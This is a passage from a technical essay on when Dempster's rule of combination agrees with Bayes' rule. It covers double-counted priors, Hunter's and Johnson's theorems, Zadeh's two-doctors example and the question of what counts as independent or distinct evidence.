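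So Pearl's question has an answer if people sometimes have evidence but no basis for a prior. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* presents this as the advantage of belief functions. One can usually make a belief-function argument Bayesian by adding a prior and some conditional probabilities, but belief functions can work without these numbers.

Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, added that priors are themselves based on evidence. A Bayesian chooses which part of the evidence to use for the prior and which part to condition on, and nothing in nature determines this division. Sometimes there is no evidence for a probability the calculation needs, and in that case Shafer thinks there is no good Bayesian argument to make.

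Pearl would still supply a prior, because people eventually have to make decisions and he held that sound decisions need ordinary probabilities, which one can get by combining the likelihoods with "reasonably assessed prior probabilities". If he is right, the extra structure of the belief function is lost before anyone acts on it. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) objects that Pearl puts the burden of proof only on other representations, by assuming that probability theory is enough unless someone shows that one of them is clearly better.

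The dispute is therefore about whether beliefs and plausibilities are useful without a prior. Pearl interprets Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence proves A, and argues that people usually want the probability that A is true. An engineer diagnosing a circuit, for example, wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves it faulty. In an exception Pearl found, someone planning a construction project might want to know the probability that shortages will force a change of design, as opposed to the probability that the design will change for any reason. But Dempster's rule discards contradictory combinations as impossible, whereas a contradiction here would only mean that no schedule satisfies all the constraints, which is a possible outcome. Pearl found only one example that fits both the belief function and the rule, in which someone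 asks years later, knowing that the project was completed, for the probability that the change was unavoidable.

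## Why combining posterior probabilities requires a uniform prior

Likelihood encoding keeps the prior out of each item's mass function, but people who assess evidence often report posterior probabilities, which depend on the prior. For example, a doctor who has seen a test result usually gives the probability that the patient has the disease, which depends on how common the disease is. Under *posterior encoding*, the mass function for eᵢ puts P(θ | eᵢ) on each hypothesis θ. Dempster's rule combines these mass functions by multiplying the probabilities of each hypothesis and rescaling the products to sum to 1.

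### Counting the prior k times

By Bayes' theorem, P(θ | eᵢ) is proportional to p(θ) · P(eᵢ | θ). Each posterior therefore brings its own copy of the prior, and for k items Dempster's rule gives a distribution proportional to

p(θ)ᵏ · P(e₁ | θ) · … · P(eₖ | θ).

If the items are conditionally independent, the correct posterior has the same likelihoods but only one factor of p(θ).

In the running example, where the prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, posterior encoding gives:

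| Hypothesis | Posterior after e₁ alone | Posterior after e₂ alone | Product | Combination | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5/7 | 1/3 | 25/105 | 0.694 | 0.556 |
| b | 3/14 | 2/5 | 9/105 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| c | 1/14 | 4/15 | 2/105 | 0.056 | 0.111 |

The prior favoured a, and counting it twice pushes a too high and halves the probability of c.

The error grows with the number of observations, even if they are irrelevant to the question. Ten such observations, each taken alone, leave the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but combining the ten resulting distributions by Dempster's rule raises the probability of a to 0.994.

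The combination differs from the correct posterior by a factor of p(θ)ᵏ⁻¹. With two or more conditionally independent items, rescaling removes this factor, and posterior encoding agrees with Bayes' rule, if and only if the prior is uniform over the hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. If the items are dependent, the error from counting the prior repeatedly and the error from assuming independence can cancel by coincidence.

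### Hunter's theorem

Hunter (2013), in *Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic*, a paper first presented in 1987, stated a more general result that also covers masses on sets. It compares Dempster's rule with *probabilistic logic*, which considers every probability distribution that satisfies a given list of constraints. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The mass functions m₁ and m₂ have the same focal elements S₁, …, Sᵣ, and these form a partition of the frame, which means that they do not overlap and together cover all of it.
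2. The cells of the partition have equal prior probabilities, P(Sⱼ) = 1/r.
3. The items e₁ and e₂ are conditionally independent given each cell.
4. The masses are posterior probabilities: m₁(Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ | e₁) and m₂(Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ | e₂).
5. The two items can occur together, P(e₁, e₂) > 0.

Under these conditions, (m₁ ⊕ m₂)(Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ | e₁, e₂) for every cell.

To prove this, start with Bayes' theorem and condition 3, which make P(Sⱼ | e₁, e₂) proportional to

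P(Sⱼ) · P(e₁ | Sⱼ) · P(e₂ | Sⱼ).

Bayes' theorem and condition 4 also give P(eᵢ | Sⱼ) = P(eᵢ) · mᵢ(Sⱼ) / P(Sⱼ). Substituting this for both items turns the product into

P(e₁) · P(e₂) · m₁(Sⱼ) · m₂(Sⱼ) / P(Sⱼ).

The first two factors are the same for every cell, and by condition 2 so is P(Sⱼ). The posterior is therefore proportional to m₁(Sⱼ) · m₂(Sⱼ). Under Dempster's rule, two different cells have an empty intersection, so the only products that survive are those of a cell with itself. These are the same numbers, and condition 5 ensures that they are not all 0. ∎

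The proof needs condition 2, that the priors are equal, only to remove the final division by P(Sⱼ), the prior of cell Sⱼ. If the priors were unequal, Bayes' rule would still include this division, but Dempster's rule would not.

A second part of the theorem covers sets that are not cells. The conditions fix the probability of each cell but not how it is divided among the cell's members. Hunter shows that the combined belief in any set A is the lowest probability that A can have under these constraints. Suppose the cells are {a} and {b,c}, with masses of 0.6 and 0.4 from the first item of evidence and 0.7 and 0.3 from the second. Combining them gives 0.78 to {a} and 0.22 to {b,c}, so the belief in {a,b} is 0.78. This is the lowest probability the constraints allow for {a,b}, and it occurs when c has all of the 0.22.

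The prior must be uniform over the cells, not over the individual hypotheses. In this example, {a} and {b,c} must each have a prior of 1/2. If a, b and c had equal priors instead, {b,c} would have a prior of 2/3, and the correct posterior of a would be 0.875.

Hunter credits the two-cell case of the first part to Benjamin Grosof's *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, and notes that both parts also follow from results by the computer scientist John Yen. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hunter thought sufficient conditions were the useful kind for anyone who trusts probability theory but wants to use Dempster's rule as a computational shortcut, because a condition that is only necessary cannot guarantee that the shortcut gives the right answer.

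### Removing the extra priors

Because posterior encoding multiplies in k − 1 surplus copies of the prior, dividing by them repairs the result:

P(θ | e₁, …, eₖ) ∝ P(θ | e₁) · … · P(θ | eₖ) / p(θ)ᵏ⁻¹.

In the running example, dividing 0.694, 0.25 and 0.056 by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives numbers in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, which rescale to the correct 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111.

One can also remove the prior from each item by dividing the posterior by it before combining. The ratio P(θ | eᵢ)/p(θ) is proportional to the likelihood of θ, so this converts posterior encoding into likelihood encoding. After e₁ alone, the ratios are 10/7, 5/7 and 5/14, in the same 4 : 2 : 1 proportion as the likelihoods 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. One then includes the prior once, as a separate item.

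Yen (1986), in *A Reasoning Model Based on an Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proposed this method for expert systems. Yen wanted to represent rules such as "given this symptom, the probability of this group of diseases is 0.8" and saw that combining the resulting masses would count the prior twice. Yen therefore divided the mass on each set by the set's prior probability and rescaled the results. The rescaled values form a *basic certainty assignment*, which measures how much the evidence changes a belief, whereas the original masses measure the belief itself. Dempster's rule combines these assignments, and multiplying by the prior at the end converts the result back into masses. Yen showed that this procedure reduces to Bayes' theorem when all the masses are on single hypotheses and the items of evidence are conditionally independent.

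Yen attributed the double counting to using conditional probabilities as masses, not to Dempster-Shafer theory, whose mass functions ordinarily contain no prior.

Grosof explains why the mistake is easy to miss. Combining any Bayesian belief function on two hypotheses with one that gives 0.5 to each leaves the first function unchanged. A system that combines such functions without specifying a prior therefore gives the same results as Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5. Grosof applied this to MYCIN, an early medical expert system that used "certainty factors" and did not include priors. In a revised version by David Heckerman, a certainty factor D runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the evidence changes nothing, and two factors combine into (D₁ + D₂)/(1 + D₁D₂). Setting D = 2B − 1 converts this formula into Dempster's rule for beliefs B on two hypotheses. For example, the beliefs of 0.8 and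 0.75 that Dempster's rule combined into 12/13 earlier become factors of 0.6 and 0.5. These combine into 1.1/1.3 ≈ 0.85, which converts back to 12/13.

Grosof treats a prior as just another item in such a system. A user with a prior of 0.1 can enter a factor of 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 alongside the evidence. But the other factors must then represent changes in probability, because a factor computed from a posterior would already contain the prior.

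Fixsen and Mahler (1997), in *The modified Dempster-Shafer approach to classification*, changed the combination rule itself by building a Bayesian prior into it, in order to identify objects. Under strong independence assumptions, their modified rule reduces to a special case of Bayes' rule. Mahler (2011), in *Dempster's combination is a special case of Bayes' rule*, argued that updating on a measurement with the original rule is also a special case of Bayesian updating.

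### The dispute over informative priors

By contrast, Jean Dezert, Albena Tchamova and their colleagues argued in *Why Dempster’s rule doesn’t behave as Bayes rule with informative priors* (2013) that Dempster's rule does not generalise Bayes' rule, because the two are consistent only when the mass functions are Bayesian and the prior is uniform or vacuous.

In one example, two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Three items of evidence, taken separately, give the first hypothesis posteriors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. If the items are conditionally independent, the correct joint posterior for the first hypothesis is 0.727. Combining the three posteriors by Dempster's rule gives 0.143 instead, and including the prior as a fourth mass function gives 0.04.

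Xu and colleagues replied that the discrepancy comes from counting the prior again with each posterior. They converted the three posteriors into normalised likelihoods, which give the first hypothesis 0.308, 0.8 and 0.857. Combining these with the prior by Dempster's rule gives 0.727. They are right, because the agreement theorem holds for any prior. Dezert and colleagues found a restriction on encoding evidence as posteriors.

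The number of surplus priors also caused an error in applying Bayes' rule. A 2014 paper by Dezert and Tchamova divided the product of the posteriors by the prior once, regardless of the number of items. This is correct for two items, but for the three items above it gives 0.4 instead of 0.727. Combining two of them first and then adding the third does give 0.727, so Bayes' rule appeared to depend on how one grouped the evidence. *Erratum of paper entitled On the Validity of Dempster’s Fusion Rule* corrected the formula to divide by the prior k − 1 times for k items and withdrew the claim that Bayes' rule is not associative.

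### The same reports under different priors

Two posteriors alone do not determine a joint posterior, even when the evidence is conditionally independent. Black gives the example of two independent experimenters who each assess the probability of heads as 0.25. Dempster's rule combines their reports into a probability of 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.5625) = 0.1. Black accepts that this might be reasonable if the experimenters had independent evidence, though he doubts that they often would. He considers the result unacceptable if they based their judgements on similar evidence.

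Independent evidence alone does not justify 0.1, however, because the correct answer also depends on the prior. If the prior was 0.5, each experimenter found evidence against heads, and the two findings together should lower the probability below 0.25. If the prior was already 0.25, neither found anything relevant, and the answer should stay at 0.25. If the prior was 0.1, both found evidence in favour of heads. Each finding triples the odds, which start at 1 to 9, so the two together make them even, and the correct answer is 0.5.

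Hunter's counterexample to dropping the equal-priors condition works the same way. Two items each give a hypothesis H a posterior of 0.9, and Dempster's rule combines them into about 0.99. But if the prior of H was 0.999, the correct posterior is 0.075. For conditionally independent items, Hunter uses the formula

P(H | e₁, e₂) = xy / [xy + O(H) · (1 − x)(1 − y)],

where x and y are the two posteriors and O(H) is the prior odds P(H)/P(not-H). Dempster's rule has the same formula with O(H) = 1. By changing the prior, one can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1 from the same two reports:

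| Prior | Joint posterior from two reports of 0.25 | Joint posterior from two reports of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.075 |

Dempster's rule always gives the numbers in the row for 0.5.

Hunter admits that the answer of 0.075 looks odd, since a higher prior leads to a lower posterior. But the two reported posteriors are fixed at 0.9, so a higher prior means that the evidence behind them favors H less. When the prior is 0.999, a posterior of 0.9 means that the odds on H have fallen from 999 to 9. Each item is therefore strong evidence against H, with a likelihood ratio of 1/111, and the second brings the odds down to about 0.08, which is a probability of 0.075.

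### Overlapping focal elements

Hunter next drops the condition that the focal elements form a partition. Let m₁ and m₂ each put 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on {b,c}. The two sets overlap in b, so Dempster's rule gives {b} a mass of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Hunter constructs a probability distribution that satisfies the remaining conditions but gives b a posterior of 0. Its prior probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c, and neither item of evidence changes them.

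Every distribution that matches these masses must give b a posterior of 0. The events {a,b} and {b,c} together cover the frame and count b twice, so their probabilities sum to 1 + P(b | e₁). If both are 0.5, P(b | e₁) is 0, and a second item of evidence cannot raise it above 0. Masses on overlapping sets generally cannot be the posterior probabilities of those sets, because masses sum to 1 and the probabilities of overlapping sets usually sum to more.

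The mass functions do not conflict with Bayes' rule if they instead represent evidence. Each has singleton plausibilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which favour b over the other two hypotheses. Combining them with Hunter's prior of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 leaves the prior unchanged.

### The lottery

Hunter thought the last counterexample showed a serious defect in Dempster's rule. A lottery has 112 participants and one winner, and the winning number is known. You see all but one digit of Jones's ticket, and those digits match the winning number. Hunter represents this evidence by a mass of 0.1 on Jones winning and 0.9 on the set of the other 111 participants. You also learn that the lottery is fair, which puts a mass of 1/112 on each participant. Each mass function's focal elements form a partition, but the two partitions differ.

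Dempster's rule gives Jones

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 111) = 0.1/100 = 0.001.

Learning that the lottery is fair lowers Jones's chance from 0.1 to 0.001. Since the order of combination doesn't matter, someone who started with the fair lottery and a chance of 1/112 would also end at 0.001 after seeing that the ticket nearly matches. With more participants, the belief tends to 0. Hunter's Bayesian calculation, which assumes equal priors for all participants and conditional independence, gives Jones a probability of 0.1 however many people take part.

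A reviewer of Hunter's paper objected that the result was not strange, since Jones is unlikely to win on either item of evidence alone, and the two together should make a win even less likely. Hunter answered that this confuses evidence that leaves a hypothesis improbable with evidence against it. In a lottery with 112 participants, a probability of 0.1 is a large increase from 1/112, so the ticket strongly supports Jones. To make this clearer, Hunter changed the example so that you see every digit and are 90% sure that Jones has the winning ticket. Dempster's rule then gives Jones a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 111) = 0.075, while the Bayesian answer is 0.9.

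Hunter's reply to the reviewer is right, but the defect is in how the evidence is encoded. The probability of 0.1 already takes the number of participants into account, so it is a posterior, and combining it with the fair lottery's prior counts that prior twice. The mass function also describes poorly what the ticket shows. It assigns 0.9 to the set of the other 111 participants, which gives each of them a singleton plausibility of 0.9, against 0.1 for Jones. Treated as likelihoods, these plausibilities favour each of the others over Jones by 9 to 1.

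The likelihood ratio needed to move Jones from 1/112 to 0.1 is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds:

(1/9) / (1/111) = 111/9 ≈ 12.33.

Calculating from the ticket itself gives the same result. Suppose ten of the 112 tickets, including Jones's, share the visible digits. If Jones has won, the visible digits are certain to match. If someone else has won, they match only if the winner holds one of the other nine such tickets, which has probability 9/111.

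A mass function with the right ratio puts 0.925 on Jones and 0.075 on the set of everyone else. Dempster's rule now combines it with the fair lottery into

0.925 / (0.925 + 0.075 × 111) = 0.1.

Yen's method gives the same encoding. Dividing 0.1 by Jones's prior of 1/112 and 0.9 by the others' prior of 111/112 gives 11.2 and about 0.908. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.925 and 0.075. In Hunter's second version, the likelihood ratio is 999, so masses of 0.999 and 0.001 restore the Bayesian answer of 0.9.

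### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known criticism of Dempster's rule is an example that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published in 1979. The version in Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh’s Example*, has two doctors who examine a patient with meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour:

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Combination |
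|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Both doctors think a tumour is unlikely, but combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes it certain. The degree of conflict is 0.99, and the rule rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1. Dezert and colleagues find it even more questionable that a tumour would still be certain whatever probabilities the doctors gave to their preferred diagnoses, as long as each ruled out the other's.

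Bayes' rule gives the same result as Dempster's rule here if the doctors started from a uniform prior and made conditionally independent observations. Hunter's theorem then applies, with the three diagnoses as cells, and the Bayesian posterior of a tumour is 1. The first doctor's observation was impossible if the patient had concussion, and the second's was impossible if the patient had meningitis, so if both doctors are right about this, only a tumour is left.

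Even the uniform prior is unnecessary here. Dividing by the prior changes only the relative probabilities of the remaining hypotheses. Because just one remains, any prior that gives each diagnosis a positive probability leads to the same answer.

The result depends heavily on the zeros. If each doctor gives 0.01 to the diagnosis that doctor had excluded and 0.09 to a tumour, the products are 0.009 for meningitis, 0.009 for concussion and 0.0081 for a tumour. The probability of a tumour falls from 1 to 0.31, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.345 each. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior is equally sensitive to the change. Black restated Zadeh's example with an arbitrarily small ε in place of 0.1 and remarked that Dempster-Shafer theory is not the only theory that has difficulty with conflicting evidence.

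Anyone who finds absurd the conclusion that the patient certainly has a tumour probably doubts that either doctor could rule out a disease completely. Both rules treat every piece of evidence as fully reliable, so they can account for that doubt only if the mass functions or the likelihoods already include it.

Dezert and colleagues prefer another example, in which the conflict can be low. One doctor puts mass 0.6 on {A} and 0.4 on {A,B}. The other puts 0.3 on {A,B}, 0.6 on {C} and 0.1 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, and would do so for any other numbers on these sets. Dezert and colleagues object that the second doctor's evidence is informative but has no effect on the result. Xu and colleagues answer that the first doctor has excluded C and the second does not favor either A or B over the other. Bayes' rule again behaves the same way, because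 the second doctor's singleton plausibilities for A and B are both 0.4, and evidence that is equally probable under every remaining hypothesis cannot change their probabilities.

To test Zadeh's example physically, Dezert and colleagues designed an electronic circuit with three lamps, one for each diagnosis. One half of the circuit sends currents through the lamps in the proportions 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the other half in the proportions 0, 0.9 and 0.1. In a simulation with both halves switched on, the proportions were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They concluded that Dempster's rule does not match how nature combines the two sources.

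But currents from the two halves add, so the circuit computes an average, as Dezert and colleagues themselves observe. Averaging is one way to pool opinions, but it doesn't treat them as independent evidence. If two conditionally independent tests each raise the probability of a disease from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is still 0.9, while Bayes' rule gives 0.988. The experiment would therefore be as much evidence against Bayes' rule as against Dempster's.

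## What independence must mean for the two theories to agree

Dempster's rule gives the Bayesian posterior if each item of evidence is encoded by its likelihoods and the items are conditionally independent. Writers on belief functions usually word the independence requirement differently. Many say only that the items must be independent, and in his 1976 book Shafer requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence".

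The items of evidence need not be unconditionally independent, as the biased coin showed. They are not in the running example either, where e₁ and e₂ have a joint probability of 0.216 rather than 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.252. The relation between Shafer's requirement and conditional independence is less obvious, partly because the two theories can agree under a weaker condition than conditional independence.

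### The constant-ratio condition

By the agreement theorem, encoding e₁ and e₂ separately by their likelihoods gives the Bayesian posterior exactly when P(e₁ | θ) · P(e₂ | θ) is proportional to the joint likelihood P(e₁, e₂ | θ). In other words, the ratio

r(θ) = P(e₁, e₂ | θ) / [P(e₁ | θ) · P(e₂ | θ)]

must have the same value for every hypothesis that has a positive prior and that neither item rules out alone. Conditional independence makes r(θ) equal to 1 throughout, but any other positive constant works as well.

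The ratio also equals P(e₂ | e₁, θ) / P(e₂ | θ), which is the factor by which e₁ changes the probability of e₂ when θ is true. Dependence between the items is therefore harmless if this factor is the same under every hypothesis. Here are two ways in which e₁ and e₂ could depend on each other in the running example:

| Hypothesis | P(e₁ \| θ) · P(e₂ \| θ) | Joint likelihood, case A | r(θ) | Joint likelihood, case B | r(θ) |
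|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| b | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 1 |
| c | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 1 |

In case A, the Bayesian posterior is still 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 (0.556, 0.333 and 0.111), as under conditional independence. In case B, it is 0.610, 0.293 and 0.098, but Dempster's rule still gives the same values as in case A. The odds between two hypotheses are off by a factor equal to the quotient of their ratios, so in case B the correct odds of a over b are 1.25 times the odds from Dempster's rule.

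Case A relies on luck, however. Suppose e₁ had occurred without e₂. The joint likelihoods would then be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the products of the separate likelihoods 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08. The ratios are about 0.89, 0.63 and 0.63, so the two rules would disagree. In general, if r is constant when e₂ occurs, the ratio when it fails to occur is

[1 − r · P(e₂ | θ)] / [1 − P(e₂ | θ)].

Unless r = 1, this is constant only if e₂ is equally probable under every hypothesis. Conditional independence is therefore stronger than necessary for agreement on a particular pair of results, but it is required for agreement whether or not e₂ occurs, except when e₂ is irrelevant on its own.

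### Grouping hypotheses

The hypotheses in the condition are the single members of the frame, so it matters how finely the frame divides the possibilities. Suppose the running example has, in place of e₂, an item e₂′ with likelihoods 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 under a, b and c, and that e₁ and e₂′ are conditionally independent given each of these hypotheses. The products of prior and likelihoods are then 0.12, 0.072 and 0.008, so the posterior probability of a is 0.12/0.2 = 0.60.

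Suppose someone cares only about whether a is true and merges b and c into a single hypothesis, "not a", with a prior of 0.5. The likelihood of each item under "not a" is the prior-weighted average of its likelihoods under b and c, which is 0.32 for e₁ and 0.44 for e₂′. Multiplying these as if the items were independent given "not a" gives 0.1408, and the posterior of a becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.0704) = 0.63. The true joint likelihood under "not a" is 0.16, which returns the posterior to 0.60.

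The items are dependent given "not a" because both favour b over c. Learning e₁ makes b more probable than c within the group, which makes e₂′ more probable. The gap between the joint likelihood and the product of the separate likelihoods, 0.16 − 0.1408 = 0.0192, is the covariance of the two likelihoods across the members of the group. It is zero if either item has the same likelihood for every member. The original e₂ has likelihood 0.6 for both b and c, so merging them would have caused no error with that item.

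Merging b and c causes a second problem, because the averages 0.32 and 0.44 depend on how the prior divides its 0.5 between them. Two people with different priors can therefore no longer share the same encoding. Combining the evidence on the full frame and then adding the probabilities of b and c avoids both problems.

### Johnson's theorem

The designers of PROSPECTOR, the expert system for mineral exploration, assumed that items of evidence were independent given a hypothesis and also given its negation. With only two hypotheses, this is just conditional independence, but with three or more, each negation is a group of hypotheses and the assumption is much stronger.

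In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed that the independence assumptions were so strong that no evidence could change any probability. Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted this with a counterexample that has three equally probable hypotheses and two items of evidence. The first item has a probability of 1/2 under each hypothesis, and the second occurs exactly when the first hypothesis is true. All the independence assumptions hold, yet the second item proves the first hypothesis. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in an older paper, and left open whether the claim would hold if the evidence ruled out no hypothesis.

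Suppose there are n > 2 mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and given each negation. Johnson (1985) showed in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that evidence can still change the probability of a hypothesis under these conditions, but at most one item can do so for each hypothesis.

To prove this for two items, take a hypothesis H with probability h strictly between 0 and 1. Independence given not-H means that

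[P(e₁, e₂) − P(e₁, e₂, H)] · (1 − h) = [P(e₁) − P(e₁, H)] · [P(e₂) − P(e₂, H)].

Independence given H means that h · P(e₁, e₂, H) = P(e₁, H) · P(e₂, H). Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling these two terms leaves

P(e₁, e₂) · (1 − h) − P(e₁, e₂, H) = P(e₁) · P(e₂) − P(e₁) · P(e₂, H) − P(e₁, H) · P(e₂).

This equation also holds trivially for a hypothesis with probability 0 or 1. Adding it up over all n hypotheses gives (n − 2) · P(e₁, e₂) = (n − 2) · P(e₁) · P(e₂). Since n > 2, the items must be unconditionally independent too. Putting this back into the equation for H and dividing by h gives

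[P(e₁) − P(e₁ | H)] · [P(e₂) − P(e₂ | H)] = 0.

One of the brackets must be 0, and the corresponding item leaves the probability of H unchanged. With more than two items, the same argument applies to every pair. ∎

In the running example, both e₁ and e₂ change the probability of a, so they cannot satisfy all of these assumptions. They are independent given each hypothesis and given "not a", but not given "not b" or "not c". A program that still ran a separate two-hypothesis calculation for each of a, b and c would get 0.556, 0.298 and 0.101. Only the value for a is correct, and the three add up to 0.954 instead of 1.

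Johnson recommends keeping the assumption that the evidence is independent given each hypothesis, and dropping the assumption that it is independent given each hypothesis's negation. For example, if two instruments with independent errors measure the same quantity, their readings are independent given its true value. But given only that the quantity does not have some particular value, the readings are strongly dependent, because both will be close to the true value, whatever it is.

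### Distinct bodies of evidence

Shafer requires that the belief functions rest on entirely distinct bodies of evidence and that the frame discern "the relevant interaction of those bodies of evidence". He illustrates the second requirement with a burglary in which some evidence suggests an inside job and other evidence suggests that the burglar was tall. If an insider might have had a stool, the frame must include the question of whether there was one, because otherwise the uncertainties in the two bodies of evidence are not separate.

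A frame can also be too coarse in a simpler way. Suppose one item of evidence proves that the truth is a or b, and another proves that it is a or c. Together they prove a. But on a frame that contains only a and "not a", each item is compatible with both possibilities, so both belief functions are vacuous, and so is their combination. Merging b and c hides how the items interact, much as it hid the dependence between e₁ and e₂′.

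Shafer explains the first part of the requirement by comparing evidence to a coded message. Someone draws a code at random, with probability pᵢ for code i, and uses it to send a message. The recipient sees the message but not the code, works out that the message means Aᵢ if the sender used code i, and so puts mass pᵢ on Aᵢ. In the murder example, the codes for the testimony are a sober witness and a drunk one, and the codes for the blond hair are a clean room and a dirty one. *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Shenoy, 2023) restates Dempster's original definition, under which two belief functions are distinct if and only if the random variables behind them, here the codes, are independent.

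If the codes are independent of each other and of the hypothesis, the items of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, provided that the evidence was equally probable under every combination of hypothesis and codes compatible with it. P(e₁ | θ) is then proportional to pl₁(θ), the total probability of the codes whose meaning includes θ. The joint likelihood is proportional to the total probability of the pairs of codes whose meanings both include θ. Because the codes are independent, this total is pl₁(θ) · pl₂(θ).

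The converse is false. Suppose the witness was also the cleaner and never cleaned the room when drunk. The probability that he was sober is still 0.8, and the probability that the room was clean is still 0.6, but the four cases now have these probabilities:

| Case | Meaning | Independent codes | Dependent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, clean | {John} | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Sober, dirty | {Peter, John} | 0.32 | 0.2 |
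| Drunk, clean | {John, Mary} | 0.12 | 0 |
| Drunk, dirty | {Peter, John, Mary} | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The belief in John rises from 0.48 to 0.6, so Dempster's rule would give the wrong belief. But the singleton plausibilities stay the same. Peter can be guilty only if the room was dirty, with probability 0.4, and Mary only if the witness was drunk, with probability 0.2. John is possible in every case. A detective with a prior over the three suspects would therefore reach the same posterior despite the dependence. Distinctness in Dempster's sense is thus stronger than conditional independence, but here the difference affects only someone without a prior.

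The assumption about the probability of the evidence is easy to overlook. If the witness, when drunk, would report a man only half the time, the likelihood of the report would be 0.9 for Peter and John and 0.1 for Mary, giving a ratio of 9 instead of the 5 that the belief function implies. Voorbraak (1995) made a general criticism of this kind in *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence*, arguing that Dempster's rule is invalid and can fail to support intuitively acceptable conclusions, because applying it implicitly involves unrealistic assumptions.

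Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, had defended the rule by showing that two fairly simple assumptions determine it. The derivation shows that no other rule meets the assumptions, but not whether a particular body of evidence meets them. The murder example shows that this can depend on a detail the mass function does not record, such as what a drunk witness tends to say.

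### Is there a test for distinctness?

Seidenfeld pressed Shafer on this question at a 1978 symposium. In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (1981), Seidenfeld welcomed the idea that belief in a claim and belief in its negation need not sum to 1, but objected to replacing Bayesian conditioning with Dempster's rule.

His main example has two unbiased instruments whose errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The unknown quantity is the correlation ρ between their errors. There are n pairs of errors, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The distribution of the x values alone does not depend on ρ, so they give a vacuous belief function, and so do the y values. Dempster's rule combines these into another vacuous function. But the joint likelihood of all the data is proportional to

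(1 − ρ²)^(−n/2) · exp[−(U − 2ρV) / (2(1 − ρ²))],

where U is the sum of all the squared errors and V is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. This can be very informative. A single pair in which both errors are 1 favours a correlation of 0.8 over one of −0.8 by about 85 to 1. All the information is in how x and y vary together, and splitting the data into x and y destroys it. In terms of the constant-ratio condition, the separate likelihoods are the same for every ρ, so r(ρ) varies as much as the joint likelihood does.

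Dempster's rule can also seem to produce more information than the data contain. Seidenfeld imagines someone who tosses a coin many times and then compiles a long list of summaries, such as the percentage of heads among the first m tosses or among every j-th toss. Each summary gives a belief function about the coin's bias, and combining them all would count the same tosses repeatedly. For a Bayesian, the number of tosses and the percentage of heads already contain all the relevant information, so the other summaries don't change the posterior.

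Seidenfeld took "distinct" to mean non-redundant in this sense, and asked how anyone could tell whether evidence meets the requirement without a statistical model. His example came from Shafer's symposium paper, which had combined several clues about the history of Shafer's house, including a neighbour's recollection and some stubs in the attic. Seidenfeld asked how one could know that these two clues were independent, and how to reformulate them if they were not. He argued that Bayesian theory at least has "the machinery for deciding whether the data are mutually independent". A Bayesian can still use dependent evidence, though the calculations are harder, whereas Dempster's rule does not allow it at all.

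Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning needs the same kind of intuitive judgement. On this view, a probability argument depends partly on a judgement of independence that the mathematics cannot supply. Shafer bases this on a reading of Thomas Bayes's original essay. If B is settled before A, the rules of the game specify the probability of A after B. But if A is settled first and we only later learn that B happened, changing the probability of A to P(A and B)/P(B) requires a judgement that our learning of B was independent of the uncertainties about A. Skipping this judgement leads to paradoxes of a kind that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand discussed in the nineteenth century.

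In a familiar puzzle, a prize is equally likely to be in box a, b or c, and someone who knows where it is tells you that it is not in c. Conditioning on {a, b} gives a probability of 1/2 to a. But suppose the informant had decided in advance to name an empty box other than a, choosing at random if both b and c were empty. The probability of hearing "not c" is then 1/2 if the prize is in a and 1 if it is in b, so the correct probability of a is 1/3. Both calculations use the same formula for conditional probability, but they rest on different judgements about how the information arrived.

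Shafer is right that no calculus determines whether items of evidence are independent, but the two theories handle dependent items differently. A Bayesian who decides that two items are dependent replaces the product of likelihoods with a joint likelihood, and Bayes' rule works as before. A user of belief functions has to encode both items as a single body of evidence or break them down and regroup them into independent items. They can use the constant-ratio condition to check whether this is necessary, but only if they can state the probabilities in it. Nobody has those probabilities for the neighbour and the stubs in the attic, and a Bayesian would have to make them up.

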